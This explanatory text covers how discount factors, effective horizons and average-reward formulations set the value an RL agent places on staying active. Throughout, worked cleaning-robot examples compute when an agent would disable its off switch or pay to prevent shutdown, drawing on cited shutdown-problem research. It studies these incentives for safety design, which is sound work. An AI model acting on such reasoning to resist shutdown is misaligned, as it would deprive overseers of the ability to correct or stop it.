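# Discount factor, effective horizon and the accumulated value of remaining active

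## Discounting, termination and what a learned value stores

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. Reward is a number the agent receives after each action, under rules set by the people who design the task. In many tasks the agent collects some reward at every step while it runs and none after it stops. Stopping therefore forfeits all later reward, so an agent that maximises reward may act to prevent a shutdown. How much it stands to lose depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of future reward. A practical question for AI safety is whether a lower discount factor, which shortens the agent's outlook, makes it less inclined to keep itself running. "Inclined" here refers to a measurable pattern in the agent's choices and does not imply feeling.

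### States, rewards and returns

A simple example is a cleaning robot with two states, "on" and "off". A state is the information about the situation that affects what happens next. While on, the robot can either keep working or press its own off switch, and either action earns a reward of 1 for that step. Once off, it earns 0 at every step from then on. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. A policy may be fixed, such as "always work", or partly random, such as "press the switch with a one-in-ten chance at each step".

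"Off" is a terminal state. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines a terminal or absorbing state as one that leads only to itself and pays 0. A task that stops at such a state is episodic, and each run through it is an episode. A task that can go on forever is continuing. Because a terminal state pays 0 forever, the same formula for adding up rewards works for both kinds of task. If the robot works for two steps and presses the switch on the third, its rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on, and they total 3 whether or not the zeros are counted. The zero is a bookkeeping convention and doesn't measure what being off is worth to the robot or its owner.

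The quantity the agent tries to make large is the return, the sum of rewards from now on, with each reward shrunk according to its distance in the future. Writing γ (gamma) for the discount factor and r for the reward at each step, the return at time t is

G(t) = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

With γ = 0.9, the robot that switches itself off on its third step has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

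Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when the rewards never stop, and it gives more weight to rewards that come sooner. In Murphy's example, an agent with γ = 0.99 values a reward of 1 at 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach, and at 0.84 if it takes 17. One can also read γ as the probability that the interaction continues at each step. An agent with γ = 0 is myopic and counts only the current reward. At γ = 1 every reward counts in full, which works when episodes are sure to end. For continuing tasks without discounting, theorists usually replace the sum with the average reward per step.

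The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from it under a given policy. The return from now equals the present reward plus γ times the return from the next step, so the value of a state equals the expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This relation is called the Bellman equation. The value of "off" is 0.

### How value builds up in the "on" state

An agent seldom knows these values at the start and has to estimate them from experience. One way, Monte Carlo estimation, is to wait until an episode ends, add up the discounted rewards and move the estimate toward that total. A robot that never switches off would wait forever. Temporal-difference learning avoids the wait by updating after every step. When the agent leaves state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it changes its estimate V(s) by the rule

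V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

The learning rate η sets how far the estimate moves. The target is r + γV(s′), and the bracketed term is the target minus the current estimate. All rewards after the first enter through V(s′), the current estimate for the next state.

If the next state is terminal, its value is 0 and the target is just r. A learning program usually cannot identify terminal states in advance, so, as Murphy explains, the environment sends a "done" signal with each reward, and the code multiplies the term for the next state by one minus that signal. Termination changes the update only by removing this term and adds no penalty for ending.

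Now suppose the robot keeps working, γ = 0.9, and its estimate for "on" starts at 0. Let η = 1 to keep the arithmetic short, so each update sets the estimate equal to the target.

| Update | Reward | 0.9 × old estimate | New estimate for "on" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.71 | 2.71 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.44 | 3.44 |
| 5 | 1 | 3.10 | 4.10 |
| 6 | 1 | 3.69 | 4.69 |

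The reward is the same on every line, but the estimate rises because each target includes the previous estimate. After six updates, the estimate equals the discounted sum of six rewards. Each increase is nine tenths of the one before, so the estimate levels off at 10, which equals 1 plus 0.9 times itself. With a smaller learning rate, the estimate approaches the same value more slowly. For η = 0.5, the first three estimates are 0.5, 0.98 and 1.43.

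On the seventh step the robot presses its switch and receives a reward of 1. The next state is terminal, so the target is 1. With η = 1 the estimate for "on" drops from 4.69 to 1 in a single update, and with a more usual η of 0.1 it drops to 4.32. So the value of a running state combines the futures that have followed it, including those in which the run ended.

To choose between working and pressing the switch, the robot needs a separate value estimate for each action. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, stores an estimate for each action in each state, and its target uses the best estimate available in the next state. If the robot makes six updates for "work" and then one for "press the switch", with η = 1 throughout, the estimates are 4.69 and 1. An agent that picks the action with the larger estimate keeps working. The immediate rewards are equal, so the entire difference comes from the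 next-state term, which termination removes from the target.

A running state can also hold value because the agent expects to end well. Murphy works through a case with three cells in a line and a terminal state beyond each end. The only reward is a 1 for leaving at the bottom, and γ is again 0.9. After the first episode, the bottom cell's estimate for moving down is 1. After the second, the middle cell has 0.9, and after the third, the top cell has 0.81. In the fifth episode the agent steps off the top instead, and the target for that move is 0. The agent does best by leaving quickly at the bottom, because each extra step discounts the reward further. A high value in a running state therefore doesn't show by itself that the agent gains by running longer. That depends on how it compares with the value of the particular ending available.

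### Measuring how far ahead the weight reaches

The weights in the return (1, γ, γ² and so on) never reach zero, so a discount factor below 1 sets no hard limit on how far ahead an agent's objective extends. Researchers summarise the reach of the weights with an effective horizon, a term they use for more than one quantity.

The most common definition of the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), the sum of all the discount weights. For γ = 0.99, this is 100 steps. The first H steps account for 1 − γ^H of the total weight, so here the first 100 steps account for 63% and later steps for the remaining 37%.

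The other common definition, given by Leike (2016) in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, is the ε-effective horizon, the smallest number of steps after which no more than a fraction ε of the discount weight remains. For ordinary discounting this is log_γ(ε), rounded up. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05 the logarithm is about 298, so covering 95% of the weight takes roughly three times as many steps as the 1/(1 − γ) figure of 100. Leike also proves that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the return is scaled so that its maximum is 1, ignoring everything beyond the ε-effective horizon changes the value of any policy by at most ε.

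Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, defines the effective horizon as the number of steps that carry the first half of the total discount weight, and calls 1/(1 − γ) the "quasi-horizon". For γ = 0.95 these are about 14 and 20 steps, which fits Hutter's remark that such an agent plans no further than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. The table gives the measures for four discount factors, rounded up to whole steps.

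| γ | 1/(1 − γ) | Share of weight within 1/(1 − γ) | Steps holding half the weight | Steps holding 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 75% | 1 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 65% | 7 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 63% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 63% | 693 | 2,995 |

Rewards beyond the horizon can still decide a choice if they are large enough. With γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away keeps about 0.7% of its weight, so a reward of 160 at that distance outweighs a reward of 1 now. The horizon is measured in steps, and the designer chooses how long a step lasts. Murphy points out that if each step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of two seconds.

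Some papers, such as *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023), use "effective horizon" to mean the depth of planning a problem requires. This depth can differ greatly from the horizon set by the discount factor. Hutter observes that a horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too short for chess.

### Training discount, stored value and behaviour

An agent's reported discount factor, such as γ = 0.99, is a setting in the training procedure. It doesn't reliably show what the agent has learned or how far-sighted its behavior is.

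The discount factor used in training often doesn't match the objective the designers care about. Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2021), in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors*, describe the usual practice on MuJoCo, a set of simulated robot-control tasks. Engineers estimate values with γ = 0.99, a horizon of 100 steps, but judge the agent by its undiscounted total reward over 1,000 steps. Tang and colleagues report that raising γ to 0.999 to close this gap rarely works well. They suggest two possible reasons. The estimates become noisier, and the differences between the values of competing actions may become so small that the agent can hardly distinguish them. Designers can therefore choose a low γ because it makes learning easier, even if it doesn't reflect what they want.

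The same work identifies a further mismatch in policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly in favour of actions with high estimated value. In theory, maximising the discounted objective requires multiplying the adjustment at step t by γ^t, but most implementations omit this factor. With γ = 0.99, the factor at step 900 is about 0.0001, so the theoretically correct update would almost ignore the late part of an episode, while the common one gives step 900 the same weight as step 1. An agent trained the common way uses short-sighted value estimates at every point of a long run, which is not the same as maximising the discounted return from the start.

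In inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour, the discount factor used in learning can also differ from the true one. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that with little expert data, using a discount factor lower than the true one can recover a better reward function.

The value estimate that training produces depends on γ, the number of updates, the policy and how the estimates are stored. With γ at 0.9, the cleaning robot's estimate for "on" was 4.69 after six updates and would have approached 10 after many more. If the robot presses its switch on half of all steps, the correct value of "on" at the same γ is only 1.82. A task with too many states to list requires a neural network to store the estimates, and Murphy warns that temporal-difference learning can then diverge, whereas it converges for a simple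 table under suitable conditions.

An agent may also lack accurate estimates for actions it does not take. Leike stresses that this can happen even when the agent has correctly learned the value of its own policy. A robot that has never been switched off during training has never made the update in which the future term disappears. Its stored value for pressing the switch is therefore either the initial value or a neural network's extrapolation from other cases, and may be far from correct.

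The behavioural horizon is how far ahead a consequence can lie and still affect the trained agent's choices. An experimenter can find it only by watching what the agent does. One test is to offer a reward of 1 now against a reward of 2 after a delay, with everything else equal, and lengthen the delay until the agent switches to the immediate reward. An agent that perfectly maximised return with γ = 0.99 would switch at 69 steps. A real agent trained with that setting might switch much earlier or later.

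Both kinds of departure are easy to construct. Suppose an engineer trains the cleaning robot with γ = 0 and rewards it immediately whenever it docks at its charger with a low battery. The robot learns to dock and so keeps itself running for years, though its training objective gave no weight to later steps. Suppose instead that the engineer sets γ = 0.999 but ends every training episode after 20 steps. This robot has a nominal horizon of 1,000 steps, but it has never experienced a consequence more than 20 steps away.

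## How much value accumulates in running states under discounting

With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 per step, the cleaning robot's value estimate for "on" rises and levels off at 10. The discounted total of any steady reward has such a limit when the discount factor is below 1.

### The sum of a steady reward

Suppose a running agent earns r at every step and never stops. The value of its state is

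V = r + γr + γ²r + γ³r + …

Multiplying both sides by γ gives the same series without its first term. Subtracting that from the original leaves V − γV = r, and therefore

V = r / (1 − γ)

If the run ends after n steps, the total is r(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this formula to an agent that receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal. The total is then the negative of the total for r = 1, so the agent gains by ending the run sooner. A later section covers this case. The table gives the totals for r = 1.

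| γ | Run never ends | 100 steps left | 20 steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10.0 | 8.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 63.4 | 18.2 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 95.2 | 19.8 |

The total grows without bound as γ approaches 1, and most of the growth happens when γ is already close to 1. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 8 steps' worth of reward, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 900, so discount factors that look almost equal can have quite different effects. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports training runs with γ at 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, for which 1/(1 − γ) is 33, 50 and 100. A linear function of 1/(1 − γ) and one other setting fitted the number of training updates before the agents moved from one policy to another. Each extra step of horizon added about 15 updates, so going from 0.98 to 0.99 added three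 times as much delay as going from 0.97 to 0.98.

When a run's length is known, that length limits the total reward whatever the discount factor. With 20 steps left, an agent can accumulate at most 20 steps' worth of reward, and raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 1.6 steps' worth.

A risk of shutdown lowers the total in the same way as discounting. If the operators shut the agent down with probability p after each step, a reward t steps ahead arrives with probability (1 − p)^t. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, derives the total value as r/(1 − γ(1 − p)). With γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk per step, this is about 50r, half the value without that risk.

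By the same arithmetic, γ can be read as the probability that a run continues. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, warn that this reading may be inaccurate when termination depends on the agent's state or actions. An agent that can influence its own shutdown is one such case, and it can raise its expected total by making shutdown less likely.

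### When the total affects a choice

The accumulated total does not affect most choices. Suppose the robot can clean the hall for a reward of 1 or the kitchen for 1.5, and then earns 1 per step either way. With γ = 0.9, the two options are worth 1 + 9 = 10 and 1.5 + 9 = 10.5. With γ = 0.999, they are worth 1,000 and 1,000.5. The kitchen is better by 0.5 in both cases, because the future reward is the same for both options and cancels.

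The accumulated value of remaining active doesn't cancel out in a comparison with an option that ends the run, such as pressing the off switch for a last reward of 1. Cleaning the hall is worth 9 more than pressing the switch at γ = 0.9 and 999 more at γ = 0.999.

When an action might end the run, the expected loss is the probability of that happening times the value of continuing. Suppose the robot can take a shortcut past a staircase, which earns an extra 0.5 but carries a 1% chance of a fall that disables it permanently. The expected loss is 1% of γ/(1 − γ), which is 0.09 at γ = 0.9 and 0.99 at γ = 0.99. The robot therefore takes the shortcut at the lower discount factor and avoids it at the higher one, even though the choice isn't explicitly about shutdown.

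The advantage of disabling an off switch also depends on timing. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an agent that earns 1 per step while it is on and has two steps in which to disable its off switch. Disabling the switch is worth 1/(1 − γ) more than being shut down, but only 1 more than doing nothing for one step, because the agent can still disable it on the next. The advantage therefore includes the full accumulated value only at the last opportunity. A test that measures how strongly an agent prefers to act now could miss most of what it stands to lose from shutdown.

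### A one-off payment for ending

Now let the robot receive a one-off reward B if it switches itself off, against r per step for ever if it continues. Continuing is better when r/(1 − γ) is greater than B, which rearranges to

γ > 1 − r/B

With a reward of r = 1 per step and a payment of B = 20, the robot switches from taking the payment to continuing at γ = 0.95. At γ = 0.9, continuing is worth 10, so the robot takes the payment. At γ = 0.99, continuing is worth 100, so the robot continues. Raising the payment to 100 moves the threshold to 0.99, and raising it to 1,000 moves the threshold to 0.999. If B is smaller than r, the robot continues at every discount factor.

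The robot might also work for one more step and then collect the payment, which is worth r + γB. This is more than B only if r exceeds (1 − γ)B, the same condition as before, so the robot does best either to end at once or never to end. Waiting one step earns r but reduces the present value of the payment by a fraction 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, r = 1 and B = 20, the robot would gain 1 and lose 2 by waiting.

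The threshold depends on how long the run could last. If only 20 steps remain, no discount factor below 1 makes continuing worth 20, so the robot always takes the payment. With 100 steps left, the threshold is about 0.9503, almost the same as for an endless run.

More complicated problems can have several thresholds. Dewanto and Gallagher cite a 1966 result by Smallwood that, in a problem with finitely many states and actions, the range of γ divides into a finite number of intervals, with a single policy optimal throughout each. A small change to the discount factor therefore usually leaves the best policy unchanged, but can change it abruptly if it crosses a threshold.

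A higher discount factor does not always favour continuing. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which one branch has an immediate reward of 10 and the other has rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. The second branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is above 10 only when γ lies between about 0.28 and 0.72. If we treat the 10 as the reward for ending, an agent with γ = 0.5 continues, while agents with γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 both end. The agent with γ = 0.9 ends because it gives more weight to the later loss. The rule that longer horizons favour continuing holds only if continuing is rewarding in the long run.

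### The price of avoiding shutdown

The next case comes closer to the safety question. The operators are about to shut the robot down at the end of the current step. It can prevent this by paying a cost c now, perhaps in energy or lost cleaning. It receives the current step's reward either way, so prevention brings it r from the next step on:

γr + γ²r + γ³r + … = γr / (1 − γ)

The robot gains by giving up c whenever c is below this break-even amount. For r = 1, the amount is 0 at γ = 0, 1 at γ = 0.5, 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99.

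Reducing γ from 0.99 to 0.9 can therefore make a safeguard effective. If disabling it loses the robot 20 units of reward, the robot will disable it at 0.99 but not at 0.9. A shorter horizon reduces how much reward the agent will give up to stay on, but as long as running earns reward, that amount stays above zero for every γ above zero, and the agent does not come to prefer stopping. If preventing shutdown loses no reward, even an agent with γ = 0.1 does better by 0.11 when it prevents it. At γ = 0 the two options tie, and the choice depends on how the program breaks ties.

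Shutdown is often uncertain. If the operators would otherwise shut the agent down with probability p after each step, permanently removing that risk is worth r/(1 − γ) − r/(1 − γ(1 − p)). When p = 1, this equals the break-even amount above.

| γ | Shutdown certain after this step | 10% risk per step | 1% risk per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 4.74 | 0.83 |
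| 0.99 | 99 | 90.83 | 49.75 |

Shortening the horizon reduces the reward an agent would give up to avoid shutdown, and the reduction is proportionally larger when the threat is remote. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 divides that amount by 11 when shutdown is certain, and by about 60 when the risk is 1% per step. At γ = 0.9 most of the weight falls on the next few steps, and with a 1% risk the agent would probably survive those anyway.

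In Saklakov's model, the most reward an agent would give up to remove the threat is exactly 1 lower, because the agent also loses the current step's reward while removing it. This maximum is 48.75 for γ = 0.99 with a 1% risk, 3.74 for γ = 0.9 with a 10% risk, and below zero for γ = 0.5 with a 50% risk. The last figure is negative because of the lost step of work, not because a short horizon makes the agent favour shutdown. If the agent could remove the 50% risk without missing a step, it would sacrifice as much as 0.67.

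In the same model, an agent that loses only that one step by removing the threat gains overall when γ exceeds (1 − √p)/(1 − p), which is about 0.91 for a 1% risk. Losing a single step is therefore enough to deter an agent with γ = 0.9 from acting on a 1% risk, but not one with γ = 0.99.

A lower discount factor reduces what an agent would give up to stay active, but it can also make the agent less useful, since the discount applies to all its work. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, describes this as a trade-off between patience and shutdownability, and illustrates it with an agent whose job is to discover facts. To be useful, the agent should prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first. But an agent with that preference will also forgo 50 facts at the first step to prevent a shutdown at the second and find 101. Under ordinary discounting, this requires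 only that 101γ > 50, or γ above about 0.495, which corresponds to an effective horizon of about two steps.

The cost c can include a penalty that the designer sets for interfering with the switch. A penalty of 50 would deter the robot at γ = 0.9, where the break-even value of c is 9, but not at γ = 0.99, where it is 99. The agent may also have other goals that count against interfering. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) makes this point about arguments from self-preservation in general, noting that staying on may serve one goal and conflict with another, such as respect for human preferences. The break-even value shows what the agent forgoes by accepting shutdown, but whether it resists also depends on everything else its reward includes.

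### A single reward on finishing

Many tasks give a reward only once, when the agent finishes. If the reward is R and the agent is d steps from receiving it, continuing is worth γ^d R, which never exceeds R. The agent collects nothing along the way, so reward does not accumulate over a longer run.

| Steps to finish | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50R | 0.90R | 0.99R |
| 10 | 0.001R | 0.35R | 0.90R |
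| 100 | almost 0 | 0.00003R | 0.37R |

As in Murphy's three-cell example, discounting here favours finishing sooner. In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli prove that if an agent receives a reward of 1 at the end of an episode for meeting its objective and 0 otherwise, its expected return without discounting equals its probability of success. The expected return therefore can't exceed 1, however long the episode lasts.

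An agent that gets a single reward R for finishing a task still loses value if it is shut down early. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps left, it would give up as much as 0.90R to avoid a shutdown. This amount rises as the task nears completion and falls to zero once the agent has its reward. With a recurring reward, the amount stays constant at 99 steps' worth of reward.

An agent may also delay finishing to improve its chances. Suppose it would succeed with probability 0.8 if it submitted its work now, and 0.9 if it checked the work first. Checking for d steps is worthwhile if γ^d × 0.9 is greater than 0.8. At γ = 0.9 the agent will spend at most one step checking, and at γ = 0.99 at most eleven. A longer horizon does prolong the run here, but only while the extra steps improve the result enough to justify the wait.

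The accumulated value is no longer limited to R if finishing one task leads to another. Suppose each task takes ten steps and gives a reward of 1 on completion, and a new task starts as soon as the last one ends. At γ = 0.99, a single task is worth 0.90 at the start and the endless sequence is worth 9.46. At γ = 0.9, the figures are 0.35 and 0.54. The designer rewards only finished work in both cases, but the sequence gives the agent a recurring reward that it loses if it is shut down. Limiting accumulation this way requires the run to end when the task does.

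### Units, and choices made partly at random

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) draws on a standard theorem of decision theory, under which preferences determine a utility function only up to its unit and zero point. Multiplying every value by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every value, leaves the preferences unchanged, so a value of 100 doesn't by itself indicate a stronger preference than a value of 10. The constant must be added to endings as well as running states, because adding it only to running states would change how they compare with stopping.

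Some researchers remove this growth by rescaling the return. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) multiplies the return by 1 − γ, so a steady reward of r has a value of r at every discount factor. The rescaling doesn't change the choices, because it shrinks any reward for ending by the same factor. With γ = 0.99, r = 1 and a reward of B = 20 for ending, continuing is five times as valuable as ending in both cases, at 100 against 20 before rescaling and 1 against 0.2 after.

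The total is meaningful when compared with a one-off penalty or reward. A break-even amount of "ninety-nine steps' worth of reward" describes the same trade in any unit, so it measures an agent's preference for continuing to run better than the raw value of its state does.

Absolute size also matters for agents that choose partly at random. A common rule, known as softmax or Boltzmann choice, picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's estimated value and τ, the temperature, controls the randomness. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) uses a version that also weights each action by a baseline policy. For a choice between staying on and ending, with equal baseline weights, the rule becomes

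probability of staying = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap/τ))

where the gap is the value of staying minus the value of ending. Let r = 0.1 and τ = 1, let ending be worth 0, and take r/(1 − γ) as the value of staying.

| γ | Gap | Probability of staying, per choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 55% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.99 | 10 | 99.995% |

An agent that always picks the higher-valued option would stay in all four cases. Under softmax, the discount factor changes how likely the agent is to stay, even though the ranking of the options is the same. The difference compounds over repeated choices. An agent with a 73% chance of staying at each choice has a 4% chance of still running after ten choices, while an agent with a 99.995% chance at each choice has a 99.95% chance.

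With softmax, the agent's behavior depends on the unit of reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) identifies the changes to a reward function that leave a softmax policy unaltered, and multiplying the rewards by a constant isn't among them. If a programmer multiplies all values by 1 − γ and keeps the temperature at 1, the gap becomes 0.1 for every γ in the table, and the agent always stays with a probability of 52%. Multiplying the temperature by 1 − γ as well restores the original probabilities.

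The table also assumes that the agent values staying as if it would run for ever. Q-learning tends toward that estimate, but other methods learn the value of the agent's own, partly random behaviour, which sometimes ends the run. Under those methods, the value of staying satisfies Q = r + γqQ, where q is the probability of staying given by the softmax rule. At γ = 0.9, the gap is about 0.2, and the agent stays 55% of the time instead of 73%.

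At γ = 0.99 the equation has two stable solutions, with gaps of about 0.22 and 9.95. With repeated updates, an estimate that starts at 0 settles at about 0.22, and one that starts at 5 settles at about 9.95. Two agents with the same rewards, discount factor and temperature could therefore differ in how often they stay on, 56% of the time for one and 99.995% for the other, because of their initial estimates. An agent that often ends its runs early has little experience of long runs, so its estimates remain low.

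### From steps to seconds

All these totals, like the effective horizon, are counted in steps rather than time. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, cite earlier work that used γ = 0.99 with steps of 5 milliseconds. One second then contains 200 steps, so a reward one second ahead has a weight of 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.134. The effective horizon of 100 steps lasts half a second. Although this discount factor seems far-sighted, the agent gives little weight to anything more than a few seconds away.

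When decisions are slower, the same number of steps covers more time. *Evaluating AI Investment Strategies* (2026) gives an effective horizon of 100 trading days for a portfolio adjusted daily with γ = 0.99, and 20 weeks for one adjusted weekly with γ = 0.95, which is the same period at five trading days a week. The break-even amount of 99 steps of reward is half a second of reward for the fast controller and 99 trading days of reward for the daily investor.

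An engineer who changes the step length can keep the same weight on a given moment by raising γ to the power of the new step length divided by the old. Moving from 5-millisecond to 100-millisecond steps changes γ from 0.99 to 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. Leaving γ at 0.99 would extend the horizon from half a second to ten seconds. If the agent earned reward at the same rate per second, the value of its running state would grow twentyfold.

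Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026), in *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control*, apply a similar correction to simulated rocket engines. They choose a horizon in the simulation's own time units and set γ to 1 minus the step length divided by that horizon. For one group of controllers, the horizon is 10 units and the steps last between 0.25 and 8, so γ ranges from 0.975 down to 0.2. Another controller has a horizon of 100 units and steps of 10, so its γ is 0.9. Its horizon is ten times as long as that of the controller with γ = 0.975, so ranking the two by discount factor alone would put them in the wrong order.

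Step length also affects how useful a myopic agent can be. Thornley notes that each action begins a new step, and expects an agent that considers only the next step to be of little use because it would seem to be flailing. That is plausible for a robot that sends a motor command every 5 milliseconds. But an agent that chooses a full day's cleaning plan as a single action could do useful work with γ = 0, provided its reward for that action reflects the whole day's results.

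## What average-reward formulations do to the value of staying active

Without discounting, the total reward is infinite for every policy that keeps earning reward, so totals cannot rank those policies. Average-reward methods rank them by reward per step. For an agent that maximises average reward, the value of staying active depends on what happens after a run ends.

### Average reward and differential value

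The average reward of a policy, also called its gain, is its expected reward per step in the long run. It is the limit of the expected total reward over n steps, divided by n, as n goes to infinity. A cleaning robot that earns a reward of 1 for each step it works has an average reward of 1 if it always works. If it works for 1,000 steps and then switches itself off for good, its average reward is 0, because its total stays at 1,000 while the number of steps keeps growing.

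No finite stretch of rewards changes the average, so theorists record the effect of such stretches with a second quantity, the differential value, or bias, of a state. It is the expected sum of all later rewards after subtracting the average from each one. For the robot that stops after 1,000 steps, the differential value at the start is 1,000. For the robot that always works, every reward equals the average, so the differential value is 0. Always working is still the better policy because a higher average outweighs any finite difference in differential value, so differential values decide only between policies with equal averages.

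### Splitting a discounted value into two parts

The mathematician David Blackwell showed in 1962 how these quantities relate to the discounted value of a state s:

V(s) = average reward / (1 − γ) + differential value of s + error

The error shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. This form requires the average reward to be the same from every state, which is true if the policy settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting.

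*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three states in a loop, A to B to C and back to A. The move from A to B earns 3 and the other moves earn nothing, so the average reward is 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at γ = 0.8 | 6.1 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Value at γ = 0.9 | 11.1 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| Value at γ = 0.99 | 101.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Value minus 5, at γ = 0.8 | 1.1 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
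| Value minus 100, at γ = 0.99 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Differential value | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Raising γ from 0.8 to 0.99 multiplies the values by about 20 but hardly changes the differences between states. As with steady reward, the common term, here 1/(1 − γ), matters only in a comparison with a terminal state, whose average reward and differential value are both 0. Wherever it is in this loop, an agent therefore loses about 5 from a permanent shutdown at γ = 0.8 and about 100 at γ = 0.99. With the average reward in place of r, the steady-reward formula r/(1 − γ) still gives most of the loss when rewards are uneven.

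### When ending is permanent

Suppose the operators are about to switch the cleaning robot off for good, and it can prevent this at a one-off cost c. If it pays, its average reward is still 1, because c divided by an endless number of steps is 0. If it accepts the shutdown, its average is 0. The robot therefore pays, even if c is a million and working earns only 0.001 per step. Its break-even price has no limit. With discounting, it was finite for every γ below 1. (The next section covers theorems about average-reward agents that avoid shutdown.)

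Average reward gives the robot no reason to prevent the shutdown sooner rather than later. If it could do so today or in a year, losing the same amount of reward either way, both plans would have an average reward of 1.

The amount of reward the robot would give up to avoid shutdown is unlimited only if the run can last forever. Suppose instead that the robot faces a 1% risk of permanent shutdown after each step and cannot remove it. Every policy then ends in "off" and has an average reward of 0. As Dewanto and Gallagher point out, the average reward cannot distinguish between policies in such a problem, and the differential value reduces to the total undiscounted reward. The robot can expect 100 more steps of work, so it would give up at most 100 to avoid a certain shutdown now. This is about the same as the limit under a discount factor of 0.99, which is 99.

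### When ending leads to a fresh start

Now suppose switching off only restarts the robot. Restarting takes one step, earns no reward, and begins a new run with an empty dust bag. The robot earns 2 per step for the first five steps of each run and 1 per step after that.

| Stop after | Reward per run | Steps, including restart | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 6 | 4 | 1.50 |
| 4 steps | 8 | 5 | 1.60 |
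| 5 steps | 10 | 6 | 1.67 |
| 6 steps | 11 | 7 | 1.57 |
| 10 steps | 15 | 11 | 1.36 |
| Never | no limit | no limit | 1.00 |

Stopping after step five is now best, because each further step delays the next run. A sixth step would earn only 1, while the robot averages 1.67 per step by stopping after step five. If the same ending were permanent, the robot would do best never to stop, since it would average 1 by continuing and 0 by stopping. A slow restart also favors continuing. If restarting took five steps, stopping after step five would average 1, the same as never stopping. With any longer restart, never stopping would be better.

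Even without discounting, a fresh start also limits how much reward the robot would give up to avoid an interruption. If the operators force a restart after two steps, the robot misses three steps that would have earned 6 in total, but it saves three steps of time worth 1.67 each, or 5. It would therefore give up at most 1 to avoid the restart. After step five, it would give up nothing to keep running, and would give up as much as 0.67 to avoid a sixth step.

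Shortening the horizon can make this robot less likely to stop, because restarting loses a step's reward immediately and brings higher rewards only later. The robot restarts after step five if γ is above about 0.51 and keeps running forever if γ is below that. At γ = 0.5, continuing is worth 2 and restarting is worth 1.97.

Learning programs sometimes treat a delay as a permanent ending. In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) trained a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast around a walled track. After a collision, a separate controller backs the car away from the wall, and driving resumes within seconds. Standard code marks the collision as terminal, so the car's value estimate falls as if it had lost all future driving. Honda and colleagues call this loss a hidden collision penalty because it isn't in the reward function. Their method accounts only for the delay. If recovery takes k steps,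 the collision reduces the value of later driving by a fraction 1 − γ^k, in addition to the penalty in the reward function. With γ = 0.99 and the average recovery of 38 steps, the reduction is about 32%, compared with 100% in the standard method.

On a simulated copy of the laboratory track, the car that learned with the delay cost had an average return of 139.7 and collided in 3% of test runs. The car that learned with terminal collisions had a return of 52.9 and collided in 70%. When the researchers treated recovery as taking a single step, the car collided in every test run. The terminal version had the largest penalty but didn't drive safely, apparently because its neural network smoothed over the sharp drop in value just before a collision. The delay cost doesn't explain the whole improvement, since the best version also subtracted the average reward during learning and had a return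 of only 47.4 without that subtraction.

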